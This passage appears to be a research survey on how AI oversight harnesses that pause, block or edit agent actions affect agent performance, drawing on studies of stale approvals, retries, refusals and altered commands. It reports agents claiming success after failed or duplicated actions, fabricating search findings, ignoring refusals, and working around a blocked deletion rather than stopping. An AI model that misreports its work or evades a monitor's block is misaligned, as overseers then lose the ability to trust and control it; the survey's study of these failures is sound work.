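*Gym-Anything-RT* (2026) gives some idea of how much worse an agent can perform when its environment keeps changing. It tested GPT-6 Luna in simulated environments that either kept running while the model thought or stood still. On tasks that involve change over time but need no quick reactions, Luna passed 20.4% in the running version and 31.4% in the frozen one. On tasks without such change, the difference could be due to chance. A monitor's pause, unlike the frozen version, stops the agent while everything else keeps running.

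*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) shows that a late approval can destroy newer work. One agent session read a protected file and queued a change to it for approval. While it waited, a second session got approval for its own change and saved a newer version. When the first session's change was approved, the harness checked who was asking, which file and operation the request concerned, and whether the permissions had changed. It did not check the file's version, so it overwrote the newer one. This was a single run, but any harness with the same checks would also overwrite the newer version.

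The reviewer in this case was right to approve the change, because it was acceptable at the time. *Approved Too Late* (2026) separates expired verdicts, which were right when made, from verdicts that were wrong from the start, and a more accurate monitor reduces only the second kind.

An approval can also become outdated when the file has not changed. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the example of a team that has spent 9 credits of a shared budget. While one operation waits for a person to review it, another spends a credit. If the first then runs on its old approval, spending reaches 11 and exceeds the budget, although each operation was within the budget when somebody checked it.

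Some results in an agent's history expire. *ContractBench* (2026) describes items such as signed download links and login tokens by when they were issued, how long they last and a test of whether the agent has copied them exactly. If an agent fetches a link that works for 15 minutes and then waits an hour for approval, the link will have expired but will still look usable in the agent's history.

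During a long wait, the harness may also shut down the agent's sandbox, the isolated environment in which its commands run, to free memory for other agents. Files can survive this on a permanent disk, but running programs, shell sessions and open connections do not. An agent that started a test server before the wait would then find it gone. *TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoids this by shutting down a sandbox only if it can establish that nothing the agent needs exists solely in a live program or connection.

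### One approval from start to finish

Suppose the agent proposes `rm -rf build` when `build` holds only files the compiler can recreate. While the request awaits approval, the user saves `notes.md` there. A well-designed harness would handle the approval in four steps.

1. **Save the call.** The harness stores the exact command before it asks anyone. *SemaClaw* (2026) stores the tool's name, its arguments and the agent's reason for the call. For a deletion, the harness should also store a list of the directory's contents, because the approval depends on it.
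2. **Wait.** The reviewer reads the command and the list, and approves after 20 minutes. The saved state has to outlast the wait. Pearson, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph*, warn that without it an interrupted case can never finish.
3. **Check again.** In *Faramesh* (2026), an approval does not start the action but triggers a fresh run of the whole authorization check. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) recommends checking that nobody has revoked the permission, that nobody has already used the approval, and that the action and its target are still the approved ones. Here the harness also compares the directory with the saved list and finds `notes.md`.
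4. **Run or refuse.** *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) treats an approval as valid for one execution in one state. If someone approves an invoice and the company then blocks the vendor, the approval lapses. By the same rule, the harness leaves `build` alone and either asks the reviewer again or tells the agent that the directory has changed, which turns the pause into a block.

If every change voided an approval, actions in a busy project might never run. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) therefore attaches conditions to each command. One example command is valid only while a production line is running and the pressure in a press is below 250, so reports from unrelated sensors and pressure changes that stay below the limit do not affect it. It is less clear whether the command should remain valid if the line stops and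 restarts during the wait. The condition holds again, but some policies require it to have held throughout. For the deletion, a newly compiled file in `build` should not void the approval, but a file that the user wrote should.

The second check still leaves a short gap, because another program could save a file between the check and the deletion. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* concludes that the gap closes only if the check and the write happen as one indivisible step. Many databases can do this by making a change conditional on a record's version. The `rm` command has no such option, so the harness would have to keep other programs out of the directory or accept a small risk.

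Even if the approved action still makes sense, other parts of the agent's history may be out of date. A harness could have the agent look around again after a long wait. But in the ALFWorld trial by Xiao and colleagues, when nothing was out of date, an extra look caused more failures than it prevented, so it seems best to add one only after detecting a change.

### When the agent cannot tell whether the action ran

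If the agent's side stops waiting before the reviewer answers, the agent may receive only a timeout, and the action may still run when the approval arrives. Ordinary network faults also leave agents unsure whether an action ran. Li (2026) studied this uncertainty in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, using 25,930 runs with nine models on simulated services such as billing, email and software deployment.

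When an action had run and only the confirmation was missing, the six strongest models first checked whether it had gone through, and created a duplicate in only 0.5% of runs. When the request was still on its way, the same check found nothing, and they created a duplicate in 56% of runs. Across all the faults that Li tested, agents that had caused a duplicate reported the task as completed in 90% of cases.

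Li proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem. Suppose an agent always completes the task even when its first request never arrives. It must then send the request again within some time *T*. If the first request is slow and takes effect well after *T*, the agent has seen the same things up to *T* as if the request had been lost, so it sends the request again and the action happens twice.

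Waiting helps only if the agent knows how long to wait. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending created a duplicate. The slow request took effect after 90 seconds, and nearly all of these agents checked lists that lagged by another two or three minutes. When the harness waited for 120 seconds plus this lag before checking, 99% of runs performed each action exactly once. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, only 84% of runs did so, even with a one-hour wait.

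A better remedy is an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognize and ignore a repeated request. When every service accepted these keys, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Asking a person also helped. Where a service gave agents no way to check, the strongest models usually asked a simulated operator and duplicated 13% of actions, compared with 28% where they could check a reliable list. The promise of a safeguard that would check before any retry led GPT-6 Sol to ask the operator less often, and its duplicates from slow requests rose from 50% to 71%.

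Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) studied 1,728 single decisions in *RetryBench*. A call to create something, such as a software release, had timed out, and a lookup found no trace of it. The call might have failed, might still be running, or might have finished without showing up yet. In one study, the prompt explained that repeating the call with its original key was safe. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra always did so. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in all 40 cases where the prompt showed only that key, but not always when it also showed a second key that was not valid for the call.

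| How the prompt described the invalid key | Safe retry with the original key | Retry with the invalid key | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second key | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |

Retrying with the invalid key creates a duplicate in two of the three possible situations. In the last two rows, Luna made no duplicates but left far more work unfinished in one than in the other, a difference that counting duplicates alone would not show.

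Another study had no key, and its prompt did not explain how reliable the lookup was. Terra chose to retry in 93% of 384 decisions and GPT-5.4 in 76%. Both retried 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" was the first option listed. Liu and colleagues do not count these retries as errors, because the prompt gave the models too little information.

The models in these studies answered without reasoning first, and one decision may not predict behavior over a whole run. An agent that declines to retry at one step can still retry later. In a supporting test, Sol left the matter unresolved in all 128 decisions, but in Li's longer runs it duplicated 65% of slow requests. The two experiments used different tasks and settings.

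When a harness holds a call for approval, it can prevent this uncertainty because it tracks whether it has released the call. It should tell the agent that the action has not run and is awaiting a decision, and it should cancel the request if the agent gives up on it.

### Waiting, working on or handing over

When an agent simply waits for a yes or no, the main cost is time, for the agent and for the person who decides.

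The agent can also continue with other work while the request is open. The harness then has to return a placeholder, such as a note that approval is pending, and deliver the real result several steps later. This works well if the other work doesn't depend on the pending action, such as editing the documentation while someone reviews the deletion of `build`. If the agent instead runs tests that read files from `build`, the test results may no longer hold after the deletion.

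When another model or a person performs the step, the agent continues from an action it did not choose, as also happens after a change of model. If the replacement takes over the whole task without the history, it also has to rediscover what the first agent knew. KC and Budathoki call this extra work "handoff debt".

In one experiment where a new agent took over a task, giving it the first agent's full history cut the remaining actions and results by more than half. Short notes cut them by only 20% to 46%, depending on the model and the type of note, but kept the opening prompt to about 10,000 characters instead of 87,000. The new agent took longest to rediscover what the first agent knew when the first had already seen a test fail and tried a fix, because the files did not show what it had learned.

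Rediscovery can also undo finished work. At 61 of the 181 interruptions, the files already contained a correct solution. Devstral left the solution working in 77% of these cases when it had only the files, and in 95% when it also had the history. A fresh agent took over every run, so these figures measure the effect of losing the history, not of the interruption itself. An agent that resumes with its own history should avoid most of this harm.

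### One reviewer for many agents

Approvals take longer when several agents depend on the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation for agents that lack a piece of information, such as the latest acceptable delivery date. An agent can ask the person or search old records. An approval corresponds to the case where no search can succeed.

In each period of the model, the person is available with probability *a* and answers at most one question. If the agents have nothing else to do, the *k*-th agent in line waits *k*/*a* periods on average. With ten requests and *a* = 0.5, the last agent waits an average of 20 periods, and the average wait across all ten is 11. An unnecessary request at the front of the line delays everyone behind it by an average of 1/*a* periods, or two in this example, so a false alarm about one agent also delays agents that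 the monitor never flagged.

If each period of delay adds a task-specific penalty *w*, the person should answer the request with the highest *w* first. When two tasks share the person, their total penalty is then min(*w*₁, *w*₂)/*a* higher than if each had its own reviewer. With penalties of 4 and 1 and *a* = 0.5, the increase is 1/0.5 = 2.

Agents with other work to do can be better off asking a person sooner. In one example, the records have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and a single search settles whether they do. An agent with nothing else to do should search first, so it needs the person half of the time. An agent with one period of other work left should ask at once and work while the person answers. It searches only if the person is unavailable, and ends up using the person's time in 75% of cases. This suggests that an agent should request approval as soon as it knows it will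 need it, while it still has other work.

Wang and colleagues also tested several rules for when to ask, using real models that chose suppliers for simulated purchases. The agents chose correctly in all 640 cases, even when they had to wait for an answer. But each step was a separate call with only the data for that step, so the agents had no long history that could go out of date during the wait.

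## Blocking an action

A block leaves the agent's history accurate, but the agent has to decide what to do next. If a monitor refuses `rm -rf build`, the agent can send the command again, meet a missing condition (such as backing up the user's notes), get a clean build by another permitted route, ask the user, or give up. The sensible choice depends on why the monitor refused.

### What refusals call for

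In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested a guard on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop, an airline or a phone company under a written policy. The guard checks each tool call against a formal version of the policy and blocks any call that breaks a rule. It blocked 1,613 calls from five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, and the researchers sorted these calls by what would have fixed the problem.

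| What would have fixed the problem | Refusals |
|---|---|
| One of the agent's own tools instead of the one it called | 534 |
| An earlier step, such as checking the customer's identity | 298 |
| Different values in the same call | 252 |
| Nothing, because the agent had already done the action | 191 |
| The customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the policy rules the action out | 153 |

Repeating the same call immediately would not have helped in any of these cases. After 483 of the refusals (30%), the call could go through once the agent had taken the missing step or obtained the customer's approval. After another 344 (21%), the agent should have dropped the action and moved on. The largest group of refusals came almost entirely from phone-company agents trying to operate the customer's own device.

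### Refusals with and without a reason

Each model attempted 278 tasks three times: with no guard, with a guard that reported only that the call had not run, and with a guard that also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange.

| | No guard | Bare refusal | Refusal with reason and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Calls stopped | none | 983 | 719 |
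| Refusals followed by the same call, refused again | – | 30% | 22% |
| Refused actions that the agent later carried out properly | – | 5.5% | 9.1% |

Bare refusals lowered success by 3.8 percentage points, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007). Refusals with reasons lowered it by 1.8 points, which could be chance (p = 0.21), as could the 2-point difference between the two kinds of refusal (p = 0.13). There is stronger evidence that reasons help agents complete the refused actions. Agents later met the missing requirement and completed 48 of 526 refused actions when given a reason, compared with 34 of 620 without one (p = 0.02).

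The largest model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored lower when refusals came with reasons (71.2%) than when they didn't (75.9%), but the reasons can't have caused most of the failures behind this drop. Of the 43 tasks it solved only with bare refusals, 35 had no refusals in the run with reasons, so the agent never read a reason. Each task ran once per condition with a simulated customer, whose answers could differ and make the two runs diverge before the guard blocked anything.

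Runs in which the agent recovered from a refused action succeeded about three-quarters of the time. Runs with a refusal and no recovery succeeded about 35% of the time, whether or not the refusal included a reason. Recovery probably explains only part of that gap, since refusals that are easy to recover from are more likely to occur in easy tasks.

Nearly all of the lost success was in the shop tasks. There, success fell by 8.6 points with bare refusals and 7.9 with reasons, while in the airline and phone tasks it changed by less than a point with bare refusals and rose by about 2.5 with reasons. In a repeat with Qwen3.5-4B, with four runs per task, the guard that gave reasons refused at least one action in 37 of the 160 shop runs, and the agent succeeded in 19 fewer runs than without the guard. If none of that loss were due to chance, the guard would have spoiled about half of the runs it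 interrupted, since it could not have affected the others. However, chance could account for much of the loss. If the runs are treated as independent, the 12-point drop has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 20 points.

Some of the loss in the shop tasks may come directly from the blocked actions. Sankar and colleagues let the agent modify each order only once, a stricter rule than the benchmark's own policy. If a customer needed two separate changes to one order, the agent could not finish the job, however well it responded to the refusal.

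### When the task needs the refused action

The direct harm to performance is much easier to see in a second test by the same researchers, which covered ordinary tasks in seven areas, including travel, finance and medicine. When the guard let agents read records but not change anything, their success rate fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

With the guard, the agents failed 1,918 tasks that they had solved without it. In 992 of these, the guard first intervened by refusing to register a patient, and most later calls then failed because the patient did not exist. In another 810, it refused a change that nobody had authorized, such as a booking, a trade or an email. No agent could have booked a trip under these rules. In the phone-company tasks, which rarely required any changes, success was 75.1% without the guard and 75.3% with it. The overall drop therefore measures the effect of a read-only rule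 on success and provides very little evidence about how agents behave after a refusal.

A guard may also refuse needed actions by mistake. In *TACT-BENCH*, Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested six models in a simulated shop, using requests that broke the shop's policy and matching ordinary requests that followed it. They tried two guards, both of which responded to a refused call with an explanation and a permitted next step. Tool-Guard applies fixed checks to the call and the shop's database. Policy-Guard has a second language model read the whole conversation and decide whether to allow the call.

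The published results include how often each model correctly refused a forbidden request, and a combined score that also counts its success on the matching ordinary requests. Dividing the combined score by the refusal rate gives a rough estimate of success on ordinary requests. Averaged over the six models, the estimate is 93% without a guard, 95% with Tool-Guard and 84% with Policy-Guard. Policy-Guard lowered the estimate for every model, although it gave the same kind of advice as Tool-Guard when it blocked an action.

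We cannot tell from these scores whether Policy-Guard never let a needed call through or whether the agents went wrong after a refusal. The scores do suggest that helpful wording does not make up for poor choices about which calls to refuse. Sankar and colleagues also ran two existing guards on τ²-bench. Agents solved 71.6% of the tasks with ToolSafe and 66.9% with Progent, compared with 72.7% without a guard.

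### When the task can do without it

The side effects of blocking are easier to measure when the blocked actions would have achieved nothing. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) built a guard that blocks such actions by coding agents. It checks whether the files, packages and functions that a command relies on exist. If something essential is missing, the guard refuses the command and names the missing item.

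The researchers first had the guard monitor 475 runs by a Qwen3.8 agent without intervening. In 79 of them, it would have refused a command. They then replayed each of those runs up to that command and continued it with a refusal in place of the command's own error, so both versions of a run had the same history until then.

| | Command allowed to run | Command refused |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 48 of 79 | 48 of 79 |
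| Average steps | 56.0 | 52.7 |
| Average tokens | 805,000 | 710,000 |

The refusal and the agent's replacement both counted toward a limit of 100 steps, so the agent with the guard got no extra steps. In 73 of the 78 cases where the agent proposed a replacement, its first replacement no longer depended on the missing item. Joshi left open whether models retry a refused action by writing the command differently, and in most of the other five cases the agent did, trying to use the same missing package through another command.

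Shan and colleagues compared a refusal with the error message that the agent would otherwise have read, so the action failed either way. Their result does not show what happens when a monitor stops a command that would have worked. Totals can also be equal because the refusal rescued some runs and spoiled as many others. If about 22% of paired runs differ by chance, as Qwen's did on HotPotQA, 79 pairs are enough to reliably detect only a change of about 15 percentage points or more in the success rate. Still, a refusal clearly did not make these agents' performance collapse, and it saved them some work.

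The agents recovered far more often here than on τ²-bench, where they completed only 9.1% of refused actions even when told the reason. The two figures measure different things, since a coding agent could count as recovering by dropping the missing item altogether. But the coding agents also had an easier problem, because an agent that learns a file does not exist can look for the right one. A shop agent may need the customer's approval or may have requested something that is never allowed.

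A harness can also handle recovery itself instead of leaving it to the agent. The guard in *APEX* (2026) checks each action against a list of what the user's request authorizes, drawn up before work starts. If the guard refuses an action, it first tries to rebuild the call from values it has already verified. If that fails, it starts a fresh agent with the user's task, the remaining work, the completed actions and the evidence that is still trustworthy, but none of the earlier conversation.

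In one benchmark, text planted in a tool's output steered the agent toward a tool that the user's task did not need. A guard blocked the unwanted call in all 2,040 cases, and a single restart returned the work to the user's task in all but 11. The agents completed 85% of the tasks overall, compared with 62% without the recovery procedure.

This was a favorable test, because no task needed the refused call. On another benchmark, with 629 cases, the guard made 74 false refusals and recovery failed 97 times. The system allows only one fresh start for each cause, so the task ends if the guard wrongly refuses the same needed call twice. Because the new agent has no refusal in its history, the high recovery rate shows that a harness can avoid most side effects by discarding the history, but not how well the original agent would have worked with the refusal still there.

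### When the monitor keeps refusing

If a monitor has a mistaken reason to refuse an action and never reconsiders, even a sensible agent can get stuck. *When the Governor Becomes the Disturbance* (Ziegler, 2026) describes an experiment built to produce this situation. An agent was given the wrong name or location for a file and had to find and summarize it. A monitor became stricter after a failed call and could block any call that repeated a failure.

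Ziegler then added artificial failures. The monitor's strictness *g* runs from 0 to 0.99, and whenever it rises by Δ*g*, the agent's next call fails with probability

min(1, α(Δ*g*)²),

where α sets how severe the problem is. The first real failure raises *g* from 0 to 0.75, so the chance of an artificial failure is 56% when α = 1 and 100% when α = 2. The call that fails may well be the correct one. The monitor records it as a failure all the same and can block every later attempt, although the call would now work.

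As a remedy, Ziegler had the monitor intervene less often after artificial failures. The monitor keeps a running average *r* of these failures. After each executed call, it multiplies *r* by 0.7, then adds 0.3 if the call failed artificially. It intervenes with probability 1 − min(1, *kr*). When *k* = 3, one artificial failure raises *r* from 0 to 0.3 and cuts the chance of intervening from 100% to 10%, so the agent can repeat the call. Once a call runs without an artificial failure, *r* falls to 0.21 and the chance of intervening rises to 37%.

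The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 48 runs in each condition.

| α | Success without backoff | Blocks per run without backoff | Success with backoff (*k* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.1 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 4.0 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 7.6 | 0.75 |

Most of the harm to performance came from three of the six tasks. At α = 2 without backoff, Gemini succeeded in 1 of 24 runs on these tasks and was blocked about 12 times per run. With backoff, it succeeded in 23 of 24. On another task, it succeeded in 8 of 8 runs without backoff but only 5 of 8 with it, and eight runs are too few to tell why.

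Ziegler built the failures into the experiment. He chose tasks that would trigger the monitor, set how often its interventions would break a tool, and labeled the artificial failures for the backoff rule. A real monitor would have to identify those failures without labels. The experiment shows how a loop of refusals can arise, but doesn't estimate how often this happens.

The fault appears to lie in the monitor's records. Nothing suggests that Gemini became erratic, and it recovered as soon as the monitor let its calls through. With a simple hand-coded agent that tended to repeat failed actions, the monitor raised success from 0.31 to 0.88 when there were no artificial failures, but lowered it to 0.19 at α = 2. This suggests that a rule against repeating failures is useful as long as the recorded failures are real. Ziegler suggests two simpler remedies, allowing a few retries after a temporary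 fault or letting old failures expire, but tested neither.

### Models that heed a refusal and models that don't

Some agents carry on as if their request had not been refused. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, studied this with a search tool. They took an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages, removed those that answered a question, and had the tool report that it had found nothing reliable. The agent was supposed to admit that it did not know the answer.

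The table shows how often each model did so, averaged over two sets of questions. The first and last columns are for an ordinary tool, which returned irrelevant passages.

| Model | Irrelevant passages | Refusal with an explanation | The same, plus advice to search differently or answer "unknown" | Irrelevant passages, with an instruction in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 94% | 97% | 19% |
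| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 100% | 100% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 57% | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 3% | 5% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 4% | 6% | 21% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | 1% | 5% | not tested |

Search-R1 is a small model that was rewarded in training only for exact answers, never for "unknown". After a refusal it searched more, and in 72% of its wrong answers its reasoning described a finding that no search had returned. Sonnet and Opus mostly answered from memory. They were right on 39% of the questions and wrong slightly more often, so ignoring the refusal was sometimes the more competent choice, but not usually.

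The wording of the message made a large difference to Haiku. On one set of questions, it admitted not knowing 25% of the time after a bare code, 34% after an explanation and 70% when the message also contained the advice. A mild warning placed above the irrelevant passages had almost no effect. Sonnet and Opus responded more to an instruction in the system prompt than to anything the tool returned. A developer who tunes a refusal message on one model can't assume it will work on another.

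Models that follow refusals also lose more accuracy when a refusal is wrong. Chandradevan and colleagues tried an automatic detector set to wrongly refuse at most 5% of answerable questions in a calibration set. On one set of answerable questions, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 32.0% to 28.3%, while Opus's went from 58.3% to 59.3%. This tool is only loosely comparable to a safety monitor, because it reported that it had nothing to offer and didn't forbid anything, so an agent that answers from memory after an empty search isn't breaking a rule.

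### When to stop and ask

When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives a message that suggests a safer path and instructs it to treat the boundary in good faith and not work around it. The difference between a safer path and a workaround is not always obvious. If the monitor blocks `rm -rf build`, building in a new directory is a safer path, but running a script that deletes the old directory is a workaround because it has the same effect as the blocked command. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had often worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

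Anthropic also says that the system stops the model and turns to the user after refusing three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. If the session has no user interface, the process ends.

Isolated false alarms would almost never trigger this limit. If false alarms were independent and occurred at the classifier's rate of 0.4%, an agent would take 5,000 harmless actions on average to collect 20 of them, and the chance of false alarms on any three given harmless actions in a row would be about 1 in 16 million. A streak nearly always means that the agent keeps proposing the kind of action the classifier blocks, rightly or wrongly. If the classifier is wrong, a user who is present can approve the action and the agent can continue. In an unattended run, the third mistaken block in a row ends the task, even if the agent would have found another way on its next attempt.

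## Editing an action

Editing changes an action into one the monitor accepts, so the agent can continue without a refusal. How well the agent works afterwards depends on whether the edited action still does what the agent needed and on what the harness records about the edit in the history.

### Three ways to record an edit

LangChain's developer reference page *humanInTheLoopMiddleware* includes an example in which a reviewer changes the file name in a write command to `safe.txt`. Suppose a monitor makes a similar edit to an action proposed by the agent that is fixing the build. The agent has found a wrong value in `settings.json` and proposes to write a corrected version of the file. Other projects use the same file, so the monitor changes the path to `safe.json`. The build reads only `settings.json`, so it will fail again no matter how the harness records the edit.

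| Record | What the agent reads | What it may wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten: the new action appears as the agent's own | It wrote `safe.json`, and the write succeeded | That it chose `safe.json` itself |
| Silent: the original action appears beside the new action's result | It wrote `settings.json`, and the write succeeded | That `settings.json` now holds the corrected value |
| Announced: the original action appears with a note about the change | It proposed to write `settings.json`, but a monitor had `safe.json` written instead | Nothing false about the files, but it may misjudge why the monitor stepped in |

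A rewritten record matches the files, but the agent's earlier reasoning still mentions `settings.json`. If the agent notices this, it will probably conclude that it wrote the new path by mistake and write to `settings.json` after all, since models often went back to their original plan in the experiments with inserted sentences. The monitor will then have to step in again. If the agent doesn't notice, it may assume that it had a good reason to choose `safe.json` and that the build reads that file.

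A silent record is more misleading. When the build fails again, the agent can reasonably conclude that the value in `settings.json` was not the cause, and it may start changing parts of the project that were fine. The record resembles the false reports of success that hurt agents in AppWorld. If the tool's output happens to include the real path, the agent can see the contradiction, but it may assume the tool is faulty and repeat the write.

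After an announced edit, the agent can deal with the real problem, for example by asking the user how to set the value. If the note gives no reason, the agent may still wrongly conclude that the corrected value was wrong or that all its files belong somewhere else. The honest note that helped agents in the grid-planning task also gave the correct value, so a notice saying only that somebody changed the path would probably help less. No study seems to have directly compared the three records using the same edit.

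### Repairs and substitutions

Suppose the build also reads `settings.local.json`, and values in that file take precedence. A monitor that redirected the write there would protect the other projects and still let the build succeed. This edit is a repair, because it keeps the result that the rest of the agent's plan relies on. Redirecting the write to `safe.json` is a substitution that defeats the agent's purpose, because the build still lacks the corrected value.

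If the harness doesn't tell the agent about an edit, repairing a file name leaves the agent wrong only about that name. It may tell the user that it changed `settings.json`, but its next steps will work. A substitution leaves the agent wrong about something its next step depends on. The substitution can then cause both a direct loss, because the task still needs the corrected value, and a side effect, because the agent looks for another cause of the problem.

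The simplest repairs fix calls that a tool would otherwise reject. In *Beyond Prompts*, Zhao, Ruan and colleagues (2026) used an automatic search to improve the harness of an agent based on GPT-5.4 mini. They tested the agent on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which checks whether a series of tool calls leaves a simulated system in the right state. The agent solved 51.0% of cases with its original harness. Better instructions alone raised this by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 7.7). When the search could also add middleware (code that sits between the model and its tools), the gain was 14.2 points (11.7 to 16.7).

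One of the rules it found corrected a wrong argument name. The model sometimes wrote `expression` where the tool expected `math_expression`, and the middleware changed the name before the call ran. Other rules converted a value to the right type or removed an unwanted layer of formatting. The agent's intention was clear in these cases, so the repairs were very unlikely to interfere with it.

The difference between 5.8 and 14.2 points does not measure the effect of such repairs alone. The middleware could also refuse a call and return an error, or refuse it until the agent had taken an earlier step. The two searches also arrived at different instructions. On a set of phone-company tasks, the search that could add middleware added none, yet its gain was 3.3 points larger than the instructions-only search's. The gains also varied between repeats. A separate run of the BFCL experiment gave 12.1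 points instead of 14.2.

Repairs helped much less when the search could write any middleware rather than only these forms of correction and refusal. The BFCL gain fell from 14.2 points to 6.5, and the gain on simulated shop tasks fell from 14.9 to 4.7. Zhao and colleagues warn that unrestricted edits can change the meaning of a call, which is especially risky in the shop, where some actions can happen only once.

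Another common mistake in the shop was combining an item from one order with the number of another, which the agent did in 8% of the original runs. The middleware refused these calls instead of repairing them, and told the agent which order the item belonged to. This is sensible because the call alone doesn't show whether the agent got the item or the order number wrong. Correcting it silently would require a guess, and a wrong guess could return something the customer wanted to keep.

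The gains also depended on the agent. When GPT-5 nano did the BFCL tasks, every harness the search selected lowered its score, by 12.8 points on average. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model needs some minimum skill with tools before this kind of search works reliably.

### Repairs with a proof

A monitor that enforces rules can look for a repair before it refuses a call. Sankar and colleagues added such a search to their policy guard, LeanGuard. Let *x* be the arguments of a refused call. The search goes through up to 32 alternatives *x′*, in order of preference, and returns the first for which it can prove that

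EditOK(*x*, *x′*) and Allowed(*x′*).

EditOK defines which changes keep the user's intent, and Allowed means that the policy permits the new call. For example, suppose 60 units of an account's 100-unit budget are already spent and the agent proposes to spend another 70. If the task allows a smaller amount, the search can reduce the 70 to the remaining 40.

The researchers replayed the refusals from their customer service experiment and tried to repair the 252 caused by a call's argument values. They had alternatives to try for 205 of these and found a proven repair for 88, typically in about 2 milliseconds.

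| Refused call | Refusals due to argument values | Repaired | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return of goods | 65 | 64 | Refund to the original payment method |
| Flight change | 52 | 18 | Payment by card instead of travel certificate |
| Request to pay a phone bill | 58 | 4 | Request for a bill that is overdue |
| All others | 77 | 2 | Another payment method |

The proof shows that the policy allows the new call, but not that the customer would accept it. A customer who wants a refund to a gift card may prefer to keep the goods if the money can only go back to a bank card. LeanGuard treats a customer's confirmation as valid only for the exact action the customer saw, so a harness that repairs an action needing confirmation would have to ask again. Somebody also has to write the list of alternatives and the rule for what counts as the same intent.

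Sankar and colleagues ran the search only after the agents had finished, so no agent continued from a repaired call. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the repaired call by itself, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. This suggests that the repairs were often what the task needed, but an agent that can find the right call is also more likely to do the rest of the task well. The figures therefore do not show how much success would rise if the guard made the repairs.

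The researchers contrast their method with shields, which are monitors from earlier reinforcement learning research that can replace an unsafe action with a safe one. A shield, like any safety monitor, may have to defeat the agent's purpose. If an agent tries to send private files to a stranger, correcting the email's format does not help. The monitor could send an empty message instead and let the agent believe that the files went out, but a refusal would stop the harm just as well and leave an accurate history.

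### Commands altered on the way

Silent edits also happen by accident. A command may pass through several programs before it runs, and any of them can alter it. For instance, `console.log("test")` can lose its quotation marks, which changes its meaning. The agent's history then shows the command the agent wrote beside the result of a different one.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, replayed 47,828 commands that six developers' agents had run on Windows, using Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. About 2.5% of the commands changed before reaching the shell. Among commands with features that make changes likely, such as double backslashes or unusual length, Claude Code's Bash tool altered 12.0%. Where it merged double backslashes, the wrong command ran without a reported error in 80.7% of cases. The changes came from how the harnesses start programs on Windows.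 On Linux, where both agents pass the command directly to the shell, no commands changed.

When an altered command did cause an error, the message pointed to the agent's own text. This happened with 306 of the 426 commands that failed because a program could not parse them. The agents retried and succeeded in 162 of these 306 cases, retried at least once and then gave up in 30, and did not retry in the other 114.

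Yang and colleagues also asked 13 models to save work in Git, a system that records versions of files, with a description containing quotation marks. All of them wrote a correct command, but it changed on the way to the shell. Only 1 of the 39 runs saved the work with the intended description. In 19 runs, the task failed but the model finished by claiming success.

A further experiment shows how much of the harm was direct. The researchers took 173 failed runs with an altered command and replayed the agent's recorded actions, delivering each command as written. The task succeeded in 137 of these replays, so the altered command itself had caused those failures. In 12 other runs, the agent had given up after a misleading error, which is a side effect of the alteration. However, the tasks allowed at most 10 steps, and a longer task would give an agent more chances to build on a false belief.

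Telling the agent about the change did not help in one test, where the tool's output included the command as sent, the command as received and the point where it had changed. Two Qwen2.5 models each tried 135 chains of dependent calls in two Windows setups. They solved 7 and 12 chains in one setup and 0 and 3 in the other, not significantly different from their results without the information. Delivering the commands intact raised their scores in the first setup by 12 and 17 chains.

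This experiment is at most weak evidence against announcing a monitor's edits. The models were told that something had altered their command, but any new command went through the same programs and could be altered too. By contrast, a monitor that redirects a write usually makes no further changes, and it can use its note to state what is acceptable. The experiment does show that an accurate note helps little when the agent cannot work around the problem.

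Yang and colleagues' remedy is itself a kind of edit. It puts a long or fragile command in a file and has the shell read the file, so the text stays intact. They point out that permission rules should still check the original command, because a rule that checked only the instruction to read the file could miss a deletion command inside the file.

### Announced and silent faults

An agent would suffer less from silent edits if it usually noticed them. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested how often agents notice tool faults. Six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks, and in most runs one tool call went wrong. Some faults came with an error message, while others produced a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list missing an item.

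| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Final state matched a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed argument | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

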